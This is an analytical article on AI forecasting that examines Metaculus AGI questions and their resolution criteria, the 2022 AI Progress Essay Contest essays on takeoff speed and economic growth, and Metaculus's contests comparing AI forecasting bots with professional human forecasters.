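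Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when an AI will learn the Atari game in under 30 minutes. In October 2025, the crowd's forecast was 28 February 2026, according to the list of similar questions on Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024). The crowd's date for weak AGI was almost twenty months later, although the weak AGI question allows 200 times as much playing time.

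The forecasts could both be right, since a specialised program might learn the game and fail everything else. But if language models have already met the other criteria, anyone who believes both dates must expect a long delay in combining the abilities or testing them together. The simpler explanation is that different people made the forecasts. The game question had only 61 forecasters in May 2025.

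Drift in the forecast date is also worse for the game question. In December 2024, its median on Metaculus was 27 July 2025, with a quarter of the probability before August 2024, which had already passed. By May 2025, the median had moved to January 2026. Forecast dates normally move back somewhat while an event fails to happen, but the probability left on past dates suggests that many forecasters had not returned to update their forecasts.

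### Are the questions about AGI?

Neither question requires a machine that can do almost any intellectual work, though many readers take these dates as predictions of one. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave about a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive by early January 2026. Two months later, they gave only a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI, according to Anthony's page. Unless opinion had changed sharply, forecasters thought a system could pass the four tests without its makers calling it AGI.

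Retitling the older question "weakly general" reduced the confusion, but the general question has the same problem. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolved the Metaculus question would not deserve the name AGI. This is slight evidence, because few people traded and the market's creator will decide the answer by personal judgement. The worry is still reasonable, because a system could pass conversation, knowledge and programming tests and build a model car, yet be unable to run a research project for months.

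The criteria can also be too strict. An AI that did all office work better than people would not qualify as general if it couldn't assemble the model Ferrari. The general question therefore depends partly on robotics, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

These narrow Metaculus criteria may measure the wrong thing, but somebody can apply them, and users can see in advance what will count. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) examines the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, which ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI. The report scores its earlier predictions every year, and rated two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. But as Lee argues, it is hard to see how anyone will score "AGI 2027".

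### Waiting for somebody to run the test

A system might be able to meet the criteria years before anyone proves it. AI companies compete on programming, science and office work, and have little commercial reason to have a system play the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge for 100 hours. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because the criteria include that game and require a unified system.

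Montezuma's Revenge was once a much more prominent research challenge. When the 2017 Metaculus question *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* closed in August 2018, the latest estimate was June 2019. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, so the criterion based on it now refers to a type of test that nobody holds regularly. The Ferrari model criterion may also delay the forecast question's resolution, because a robotics company that could automate a factory might never bother with a hobby kit.

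The resolution rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. Developers can resolve either question with a credible statement, and the general question accepts a similar task in place of the Ferrari task. The panel could also rule on a system whose abilities were obvious. But a company would need a reason to make such a statement, and an honest panel might hesitate to credit a system with an ability nobody had shown.

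Forecasters can allow for the delay between a system becoming capable and being tested. Someone who thinks a capable system exists now but expects no test before 2028 should forecast 2028, and may be right. A reader would be mistaken to take that date to mean that AI lacked the ability until then.

### Who forecasts, and for what reward?

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the people who choose AGI questions are probably more interested in AI than most. They may also be more inclined to believe that AGI is close, but that doesn't mean their forecasts are too early. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated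 progress. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. A crowd with more interest in AI may therefore forecast better than a representative one, at least over short periods.

Forecasters on Manifold answered a copy of the same general question, and their expected date was 2036. That date is a mean, and a small chance of a very late date can raise a mean a lot, so it doesn't clearly conflict with Metaculus medians around 2032.

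The reasons users give are a less reliable guide than their forecasts. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded the "key factors" on the general question's page and the direction in which each would move the date. A Chinese war with Taiwan, strong regulation and a collapse in funding were all listed as making AGI come earlier. These labels look reversed, perhaps because of how the site handled date questions, so they are not a sound basis for explaining the median.

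Forecasters also have little to gain from an accurate forecast. Someone who made an excellent forecast in 2020 has waited years without a score. The eventual score may also be tiny, because the days after an early resolution count as zero. If that rule applies here and the weak question resolves in September 2027, it will have been open for about 4% of its scheduled period. A forecaster who had averaged 60 points until then would finish with about 2.5. Forecasters who want a high leaderboard rank would do better to work on questions that close soon.

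The forecasts have some value despite the low rewards, because many people care about AGI and like to have their view on record. But low rewards make it easier to leave an old forecast in place or copy the crowd, and someone who enters an extreme date to make a point faces no penalty in the near future.

### An expert panel and a model-based forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Lee reports that LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This definition is much more demanding than the Metaculus tests of knowledge and programming, but it doesn't require a robot.

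In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts' median date was 2050. The Institute's figure is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely, so the median without that condition would be later. In June, the general question on Metaculus had a median of February 2033. Much of the seventeen-year gap could come from different definitions of AGI. Someone could, without contradiction, expect a system that passes the four Metaculus tests in 2033 and one that outperforms leading lawyers, analysts and engineers at a reasonable price in 2050.

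The AI Futures Project forecasts different milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the "automated coder", a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company could reach this milestone with a system that couldn't play Atari games or build a model car, so the date can't be compared directly with the forecasts for either Metaculus question.

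The group had based its model on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies.

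METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. With such a system, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

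In one method, the forecasters ran the model with many assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large. The method therefore relies on a small set of runs that the forecasters had recently considered unlikely. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

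AI that can automate all white-collar work would meet most of the LEAP definition, except perhaps the limit on cost. A 35–65% chance of such AI before 2028 therefore conflicts with the experts' median of 2050, though the experts answered six months earlier. The forecast is harder to compare with Metaculus's general question, on which the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by late March 2028. Such AI would presumably pass that question's knowledge and programming tests, but the question would remain open until some system had built the car.

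That Metaculus reading dates from about two weeks before the AI Futures update, so it may not reflect METR's estimate. Others interpreted the evidence differently. thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks than such models predicted. Between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success also grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR's report is hard to check against this because Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks that could stop progress from accelerating further.

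## The AI Progress Essay Contest

In February 2022, Metaculus offered $6,500 of its AI tournament's prize money for essays, to collect the arguments that forecasts such as its date for AGI don't include. In the FAQ for its *AI Progress Essay Contest*, Metaculus explained that a probability doesn't show what is driving it or what anyone should do about it. Forecasters sometimes discussed these things in the comments, but they weren't paid for it.

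Metaculus asked for "fortified essays", which embed live forecasts in an argument. Each entry had to include at least three forecasts from a list of related questions and could be up to 3,000 words long. The contest closed on 16 April 2022 with more than 20 entries. Metaculus offered five prizes, from $2,250 to $500, and named them after Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher known for his writing on the limits of AI.

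Quality counted for two-thirds of the judges' ratings and relevance for one-third. Quality meant originality, a solid understanding of forecasting and machine learning, and prose that educated non-specialists could enjoy. Metaculus also wanted essays that combined forecasts from the tournament into a coherent view of AI's future. Accuracy was not a criterion, and many of the predictions would take decades to check. The contest page shows three judges in image files named "jack", "owain" and "tamay". The second was probably Owain Evans, one of the tournament's advisers, and the third was possibly Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who later worked with one of the winners.

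Four people won the five prizes. Ege Erdil won two, and Marius Hobbhahn, AABoyles and a user called steven0461 won one each. AABoyles examined whether recent AI milestones had surprised Metaculus users.

### From AGI to a transformed economy in three months

Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff* is about how quickly the world would change once AGI existed. Let x be the output of AI systems and f the amount that people spend on improving them, both as a share of present gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year). While people do the research,

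dx/dt = r f^(1+B)

where r sets the speed and B the acceleration. Once AI can replace the researchers, its own output also goes into improving it:

dx/dt = r (x + f)^(1+B)

When x is much larger than f, this is close to dx/dt = r x^(1+B). Dividing by x gives the growth rate, r x^B.

If B were zero, the growth rate would be constant and x would double at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic: the growth rate rises with x, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. With B = 0.5, each takes about 71% as long. If the first doubling takes 70 days, the second takes 50 and the third 35, and the whole endless series adds up to only about eight months. In general, x becomes infinite after a time

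t = x₀^(−B)/(B r)

where x₀ is its starting value. No real economy can do this, so the date, which Erdil calls the singularity, is best read as a stand-in for radical economic change.

Erdil took B = 0.5 from David Roodman's model of the history of world output. He estimated r from AI software revenue, which he put at $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and from investment of about $100 billion a year. These figures give an r of about 3, some 60 times the value for human history. If AGI arrived immediately and the whole world economy went into improving it (x₀ = 1), the singularity would come eight months later.

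The three-month figure in Metaculus's summary of the winning essays is based on Erdil's median assumption that the economy would be about 90 times its present size when AGI was deployed, with about 7% of it going into improving AI. If it doubled every 20 years, the economy would need about 130 years to grow that much. When Erdil used the community's expectations instead, his median rose to one year. With the economy at its 2022 size and the same 7%, his formula gives about two and a half years. In this model, takeoff is slower if AGI arrives early, which Metaculus's summary leaves out.

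The least reliable number is r, because it rests on a single year's rise in software sales. Erdil's method also uses B to calculate r. With the same sales figures, the eight months would become nineteen if B were 0.4 and three if B were 0.6. He treated B and r as independent, though he gave r a wide enough range to cover much of this variation. A harder problem is that he estimated r when AI revenue was about 0.05% of GWP and applied it to a world where AI output rivals the entire economy. Shortages of chips, power or factories could slow growth long before AI output gets that large.

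Erdil recognised that a sudden switch from human to AI research is also unrealistic. In a second version of the model, an exponent ρ rises as AI takes over more research tasks, and growth becomes hyperbolic once ρ passes 1/(1 + B), which is two-thirds if B = 0.5. In this version, the economy typically grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity, so people would see AGI coming a year or two ahead. Erdil gave a 50% chance that GWP would double over four years before it first doubled over one year, a test of slow takeoff proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The result depends on how fast ρ rises, which Erdil said he had too little data to estimate.

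### Counting the doublings

Erdil's second winning essay, *Phase transitions and AGI*, looks at economic history for signs of when growth might next accelerate. It uses the economist Robin Hanson's division of the past into foraging, farming and industrial phases. World output doubled roughly every 100,000 years in the first phase, every 1,000 in the second and every 10 to 20 in the third. The phases are much closer in length when measured in doublings, with about 8.9 for foraging, 7.5 for farming and 10 so far for industry. Erdil asked how many more doublings would pass before the next transition. He gave a 65% chance that AI would cause the transition if it came in the next century or so.

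He assumed that a phase is equally likely to end at any point, however many doublings it has already lasted, and that the rate at which phases end is unknown. The three phases add up to 26.4 doublings, during which two phases ended. He ran a simulation, but his assumptions also lead to a simple formula for the probability that the industrial phase ends within the next d doublings:

P(d) = 1 − (26.4/(26.4 + d))²

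This reaches 50% at about 11 doublings, or some 220 years at the current pace. For two doublings it is 14%.

Erdil then asked how much evidence someone would need to expect a transition within two doublings. A 14% chance means odds of about 0.16 to 1, so the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 6 to make them even. This multiplier is called a Bayes factor, and a factor of 6 means that the state of AI in 2022 would have to be six times as likely if a transition were close as if it were further away. Erdil thought that the evidence was much weaker than that.

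According to Metaculus's summary, a factor of about 6 would justify expecting faster growth within about 20 years. But that factor applies to two doublings, which take about 40 years. For one doubling, or about 20 years, the formula gives a 7% chance of faster growth, so the required factor is about 13.

Even a factor of 13 is not enormous, since four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if a transition is near, would give a factor of 16. But it is hard to find evidence that is really independent and to agree on how likely it is under each hypothesis.

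The prior is also sensitive to the assumed distribution of phase lengths. When Erdil tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for extremely long phases, the median rose from 11 further doublings to about 175. He reasonably preferred the shorter version because so much growth is probably physically impossible. But he also assumed that a phase doesn't become more likely to end as it goes on. Someone who thinks phases typically last about eight doublings could conclude from the same data that the industrial phase is overdue to end. Erdil reported somewhat more pessimistic results from a gamma distribution, which can represent a typical length, but two completed phases are too few to tell which assumption is right.

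When *Phase transitions and AGI* appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, readers questioned whether there were distinct phases, and some thought continuous, hyperbolic acceleration fitted history better. Erdil replied that he would expect another phase shift even if AI could replace human labour. He also said that a hyperbolic trajectory "just seems like wishful thinking to me", which is hard to reconcile with *Hyperbolic takeoff*.

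One reader then cited estimates that Britain's economy grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, much faster than other farming societies, and by 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. Erdil accepted that this was evidence for a smoother model and that the picture was less clear than he had thought. If growth has no distinct phases, there are no completed phases to count, so the required factor of 6 has no basis.

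### Reaching 2050 without transformative AI

steven0461 (2022), in *Looking ahead to 2050*, considered a future in which transformative AI has not arrived by the middle of the century. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The essay describes a dozen ways this future could come about. The likeliest, at 21%, is that building such a system takes much more computing power than the baseline forecast assumes. Next come coordination by regulators and others to prevent or delay large AI projects, at 16%, and a catastrophe that happens first, at 14%. Those three add up to 51%, so the remaining scenarios matter almost as much.

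Each percentage is conditional on transformative AI not arriving by 2050. At the time, Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI was 2057, so they thought it slightly more likely than not that general AI would not arrive by 2050. If that probability was 55%, and if general AI would be transformative, the computing-power scenario had an overall probability of about 12%.

The crowd later considered such a future much less likely. In a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), users gave a 12% chance to "AI-Fizzle", in which AI progress stalls. If 12% were the whole chance of reaching 2050 without transformative AI, steven0461's 21% would come to less than 3% overall. A narrower question, Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence*, also requires no major global conflict by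 then. In October 2024, its 89 forecasters put the chance at 5%. Neither question matches the essay's scenarios exactly, since a world could have AGI that never transforms the economy.

The division into scenarios also depends on being able to assign each future to a single cause. But high computing costs would make coordination easier, because regulators would have fewer and larger projects to watch. If both delayed transformative AI past 2050, assigning that future to one scenario or the other would be somewhat arbitrary.

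### Fast and slow takeoff at once

Hobbhahn's essay, *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, compared Metaculus forecasts that should have agreed with each other. He called a takeoff fast if superintelligence came less than two years after AGI.

| Question | Median in early 2022 |
|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 2042 |
| Time from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 13.5 months in one version, 7.15 in another |
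| First general AI, under stricter criteria | 2057 |
| Growth in world output averages over 6% for ten years | 2081 |
| World output first exceeds its previous peak by 30% | 2098 |
| Growth in world output averages over 10% for ten years | 2131 |

Forecasts on the questions directly about takeoff imply that superintelligence, defined as an AI better than people at basically every task, would arrive around 2043. Such a system could presumably do the research and much of the work that limit economic growth, yet the crowd didn't expect a year of 30% growth until about 55 years later.

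The dates for AI alone conflict even more clearly. The median forecasts put superintelligence about fourteen years before the first general AI. That order is impossible, because a superintelligence could pass the tests for general AI. Hobbhahn compared it to expecting a person on Mars before one in the stratosphere.

Another contest entry, *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, goes a long way towards reconciling the economic forecasts. Its figures are from 28 February 2022, when users gave a 67% chance that 30% growth would come within 15 years of human-level AI. Suppose that such growth can come only from AGI. By any date, its probability is then at most

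P(AGI by that date) × 0.67

and this product can't reach 50% until the probability of AGI reaches about 75%. The crowd put that point at 2090. Allowing up to 15 years for the growth to follow gives a median between 2090 and 2105, although the median for AGI itself was around 2055.

Hobbhahn's date of 2098 for 30% growth falls inside that range. The other entry recorded 2127 for the same question, which leaves a gap of about two decades. The calculation also assumes that the 67% applies equally to an AGI built in 2040 and one built in 2090.

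The crowd could therefore have expected fast growth if AGI transformed the economy at all, while leaving a one-in-three chance that it wouldn't. AGI might be too expensive to use widely, for example, or might cause a disaster. Another forecast supports this reading, because users expected 25% growth to come 3.6 years after AGI if both happened. The long gap between the medians doesn't measure the length of a takeoff, though Hobbhahn interpreted it as mild evidence against a fast one.

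Conditional probabilities can't explain why the forecasts placed superintelligence before a less capable general AI. Hobbhahn suggested that different people might have answered the two sets of questions, which is the most plausible explanation. Users forecasting the time to superintelligence had to assume that weakly general AI already existed, and they may not have compared their answer with the date for general AI. A smaller version of the contradiction remained in October 2026.

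### What the essays added

Hobbhahn contributed most directly to understanding Metaculus's numbers. Using only forecasts already on the site, he found a contradiction that scoring could not have revealed for decades. Erdil's essays rely more on outside data and are valuable mainly because readers can change his assumptions and see how the results change, which they can't do with the crowd's median. The contest produced no evidence that writing essays made anyone's forecasts more accurate.

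*Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence* drew on Hobbhahn's essay almost immediately. Its author had thought that the superintelligence questions started from different versions of AGI, and a footnote credits Hobbhahn with pointing out that both start from the weaker one. There is little evidence that the essay was used outside the contest.

Erdil later worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, with Besiroglu. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his later median as about 30 to 35 years or more until annual growth in the United States exceeds 5%. That is sooner than the 40 years for which he had demanded a Bayes factor of 6, but 5% growth in one country is much easier to reach than a new phase of the world economy. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Besiroglu still expected explosive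 economic growth but did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. *Hyperbolic takeoff* had given AI's rapid self-improvement as one cause of such growth.

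## Contests between AI systems and human forecasters

In July 2024, Metaculus launched the AI Forecasting Benchmark, a series of contests in which AI systems make the forecasts. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the series with the $532,400 grant for comparing language models with people. The entrants are bots, programs that typically gather news about a question, send it to a language model such as GPT or Claude, and submit the probability the model returns.

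The bots forecast events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers. Testing a model on old questions is easier, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training, or its web searches may return articles written after the event. Either would make the model seem better at forecasting than it is.

### How the contests work

Metaculus announced four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes. In the first, five to ten yes-or-no questions opened every day and stayed open for 24 hours. Metaculus required bots to submit their forecasts automatically and hid the Community Prediction so that they couldn't copy it. Only the forecast standing when a question closed counted. At first, Metaculus used thresholds to turn numeric questions into yes-or-no ones, because it wanted to test reasoning rather than skill with its software.

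Ten Pro Forecasters answered some of the same questions in a private project. In the Spring 2026 contest, they answered 99 of the 297 scored questions and had three days for each, according to Metaculus. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots made their forecasts in the last 90 minutes of those three days, without seeing what the Pros had said.

Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for binary questions. The Pro team included all ten Pros, and the bot team included the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing the bots by their scores on the questions used for the comparison would have favoured bots that got lucky on those questions.

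### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

A Brier score depends partly on how hard the questions are, which is why the audits of Metaculus's AI record were so difficult to interpret. The peer score largely avoids this problem by comparing people or bots on the same question. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, and the N other forecasters gave it p₁ to p_N, then

peer score = 100 × (ln p − (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

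A peer score of zero means average accuracy, and the scores of all the forecasters on a question add up to zero. Metaculus normally averages the peer score over a question's lifetime, but the contests use a "spot" version, taken when the question closes. Against ordinary Metaculus users, the Community Prediction averages 14.8, good enough to have ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

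The head-to-head score is the same thing with only two forecasters, here the two teams:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 80%. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or −29. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or +69. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −11.3 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the Pros, for example, 71% when the Pros gave 80%.

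### Six rounds

The first four results come from Metaculus's analysis of the second quarter of 2025. The interval for Summer 2026 is an estimate from the reported p-value of 0.935.

| Round | Question types | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | Binary | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | Binary | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | Binary, numeric, multiple choice | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
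| Q2 2025 | Binary, numeric, multiple choice | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | Binary, numeric, multiple choice | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | Not stated | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros came out ahead in all six rounds, but only three of their leads were too large to put down to luck. Metaculus's headlines made the early changes sound more definite than they were. According to its list of posts, it announced in February 2025 that bots were "closing the gap" and in June that the Pros had crushed them. The first headline was based on a change of 2.4 points, when each score had a margin of error of about ten. A staff member later conceded that this headline was "a bit dramatic".

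The improvement between mid-2025 and Spring 2026 is much better established, because the difference of about 19 points is roughly four times its standard error. Metaculus reported it in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). Three months later, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the two teams were closer still, though the change since the spring was far too small to be significant.

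The teams may still differ in skill despite these two results. The Spring interval makes a Pro lead of more than about five points unlikely, but it is compatible with a smaller lead for either side. The Pros also scored higher on 64% of the Spring questions. If each team were equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

But a team that wins most of the questions isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, if the Pros say 95% and the bots say 90% on a series of questions, the Pros gain about 5 points on the bots each time the event happens and lose 69 each time it doesn't. If the events happen 93% of the time, the teams finish about level, although the Pros win 93 questions out of 100. Spring had a milder version of this pattern, with the bots winning less often but by larger margins.

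The individual results still favour the Pros. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros beat every bot on the shared questions. Nine Pros did so in Spring 2026, but only four did in the summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places.

### Comparing one round with another

The scores are relative, so the bots' score can fall if the Pros improve. By mid-2025, the ten Pros had worked together for several quarters. Those Metaculus asked thought that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than new AI tools.

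Wilson and Bash note that Metaculus also added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, and that these were harder for bots. In the second quarter, bots scored −20.0 overall, with −14.8 on binary questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple choice. The 2024 contests had only binary questions, and the binary score of −14.8 is within the margin of error of both 2024 scores.

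Metaculus also ran some bots that barely changed, which give a rough idea of how the competing bots improved or declined. A simple bot using GPT-4o finished 4th of 55 in the first contest, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. That suggests the other bots were getting better while the team's score against the Pros got worse. Ranks are a crude measure because late entrants start in the middle of the table, and Metaculus adjusted the bot's prompt and news source over time.

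The question mix can't explain the jump in Spring 2026, because bots improved on all three question types, scoring −2.5 on binary questions. Easier questions could explain part of it, since two teams that are nearly certain of most answers will get close scores whatever their skill. The gap between the teams varied much less from question to question in the spring, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, compared with 42 in mid-2025. But if the Summer contest had about 100 shared questions, as the others did, the teams disagreed considerably more than in the spring and the bots still finished level. Real improvement is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the change.

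### FutureEval and its projections

In February 2026, Metaculus made the contests part of a larger programme called FutureEval. It had already moved to three seasons a year, with $50,000 in prizes for each, and begun taking most questions from its regular feed so that it could also compare bots with the Community Prediction. FutureEval added a leaderboard of AI models. Metaculus gives every major model the same simple prompt and a news summary, then compares its forecasts with those of other models and people. The skill score is roughly on the scale of a peer score, with GPT-4o set to zero.

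Metaculus plots each model's score against its release date and fits a line through the models that set new records. At the launch, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models could pass the community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. In a copy of the leaderboard in Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, probably from early 2026, the Pros appear to have scored 36.0 and the community 22.4, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had 19.5. Astral Codex Ten put the rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI models would catch up with the community in about three months and the Pros in about eighteen, which accounts for the projected dates.

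The first date seems to have been slightly too early. According to Astral Codex Ten, models were approaching the Community Prediction in May but had not passed it. It is too soon to judge the second date, although the bot team had nearly matched the Pros a year before it. The projection covered models given a simple prompt, whereas the bot team combined ten heavily customised programs. In the spring, the best of Metaculus's simple bots came 18th of 173.

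Extrapolating in a straight line also assumes that progress won't level off near the best human scores. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers sceptical of near-term superintelligence, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves, so better forecasters could improve little. Scores close to zero at this point fit both their prediction and a continuing trend. If the bots' lead over the Pros reached ten or twenty points, that would be strong evidence against their prediction.

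### What makes a bot accurate

On 16 May 2026, Metaculus published a synthesis that drew on 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside papers, articles and benchmarks. The language model was the most important factor in the first four contests. Metaculus's own bots did one internet search, ran a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combined the answers, yet one of them finished in the top six in every contest and first in one.

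By autumn 2025, most entrants were using a leading model, and the rest of each bot's program began to matter more. The top five customised bots beat a simple bot with GPT-5 by 5 to 11 points per question. The synthesis equates this gap with about nine months of progress in the models. Bots that drew their research from several sources tended to score higher, but no search service was clearly better than the others.

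Most winners combined several forecasts. Combining helps only up to a point, because weak bots make the combined forecast worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26.

Bots also gained from adjusting a forecast after making it. One method, called Platt scaling, is a more flexible relative of extremising:

adjusted odds = c × (original odds)^b

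An analyst chooses b and c to fit past results. If c is 1 and b is 0.8, a 90% forecast becomes about 85%. When Metaculus applied the method to bots' forecasts from early 2025, their Brier score on binary questions improved by 0.016.

A cruder adjustment is to cap extreme forecasts, which 38% of the autumn winners did. With the log score, lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 97% lowers the score by 3 points if the event happens and raises it by 340 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if the bot is wrong more than about once in 117 such forecasts. Bots can easily be wrong that often, because they sometimes misread a question's units or conclude that an open question has already resolved.

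The evidence for much of this advice is weak. It comes largely from surveys in which bot makers described their own programs, and many of the differences could be due to chance. In the Spring 2026 survey, Metaculus tested 33 features and found none that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Money and development time don't seem to have mattered much either, and hobbyists made seven of the top ten Spring bots.

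### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a tournament of about fifty questions, held three times a year and open to both people and bots. A bot from the company Preseen came third in Spring 2026. On 5 September, a bot won for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

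In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a 15% chance that a bot would win that Cup and a 95% chance that a bot would win one before 2030. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so the first forecast wasn't necessarily bad, but it shows that many people who knew the contest well expected humans to win at least once more.

The Cup is weaker evidence about skill than the comparison with the Pros. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and with only fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. If twenty equally skilled entrants competed and half of them were bots, bots would take at least three of the top five places half the time, and both first and second place about a quarter of the time. A developer who enters two bots also has two chances to place highly by luck.

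Entrants in the Cup also earn points for being close to the right answer for longer, so a bot that checks the news every day has an advantage over a person who has to fit forecasting around a job. That is a real strength, but it is different from forecasting better at a given moment. Once the Community Prediction appears, a bot can also start from the crowd's forecast, which it can't do in the matched contest. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, described the AI results in recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

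The Summer contest with the Pros covered roughly the same season as the Cup. Four Pros finished ahead of every bot when answering the same questions. Together, the two results suggest that the best bots now beat nearly everyone who forecasts on Metaculus for fun, and are about as good as the small group Metaculus pays.

### Bots on a site for people

Bots are becoming ordinary users of Metaculus. In the Cup that ended in September, only human entrants shared the $5,000 prize. Metaculus is hosting a 2027 contest for Astral Codex Ten in which bots can win part of a $10,000 pool, and it will post its own AI forecasts on every question.

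Metaculus also has a new tool called Autocast, which produces an AI forecast for almost any question a user types in. In a livestream with the writer Richard Hanania, Metaculus's director of product, Sylvain Chevalier, used it to forecast a war between the United States and China and the chance that AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Users no longer have to wait for moderators to approve a question and a crowd to forecast it. But nobody will be able to score the forecast about AI killing people for decades, and a vaguely worded question may never have a clear answer.

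Cheap AI forecasts also compete with the Pros' paid work. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

In September 2025, bots didn't count towards the Community Prediction by default, but Metaculus could include them on individual questions. That month, lsabor (2025), a contributor to the site's code, proposed including them by default on all new questions. Colleagues asked for other changes first and suggested the new default might start on 1 January. It is unclear whether Metaculus adopted it.

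Including bots in the Community Prediction would have a large effect because it gives recent forecasts so much weight. On a question with 100 forecasters, a dozen bots that updated every day would usually have the newest forecasts, so they could largely determine the result. Many bots use the same few language models and would tend to make the same mistakes. The site's past accuracy came from human forecasters, so it would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the new aggregate. Excluding bots doesn't keep AI out completely, since people can ask a chatbot before they forecast.

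### News questions and AI milestones

The contests mostly measure skill at forecasting the news over a few months. Typical Spring questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Some questions were about AI, but in its analyses Metaculus breaks down the scores by type of question, not by subject. Good results on petrol prices and elections don't show that bots can predict when an AI system will pass a difficult test.

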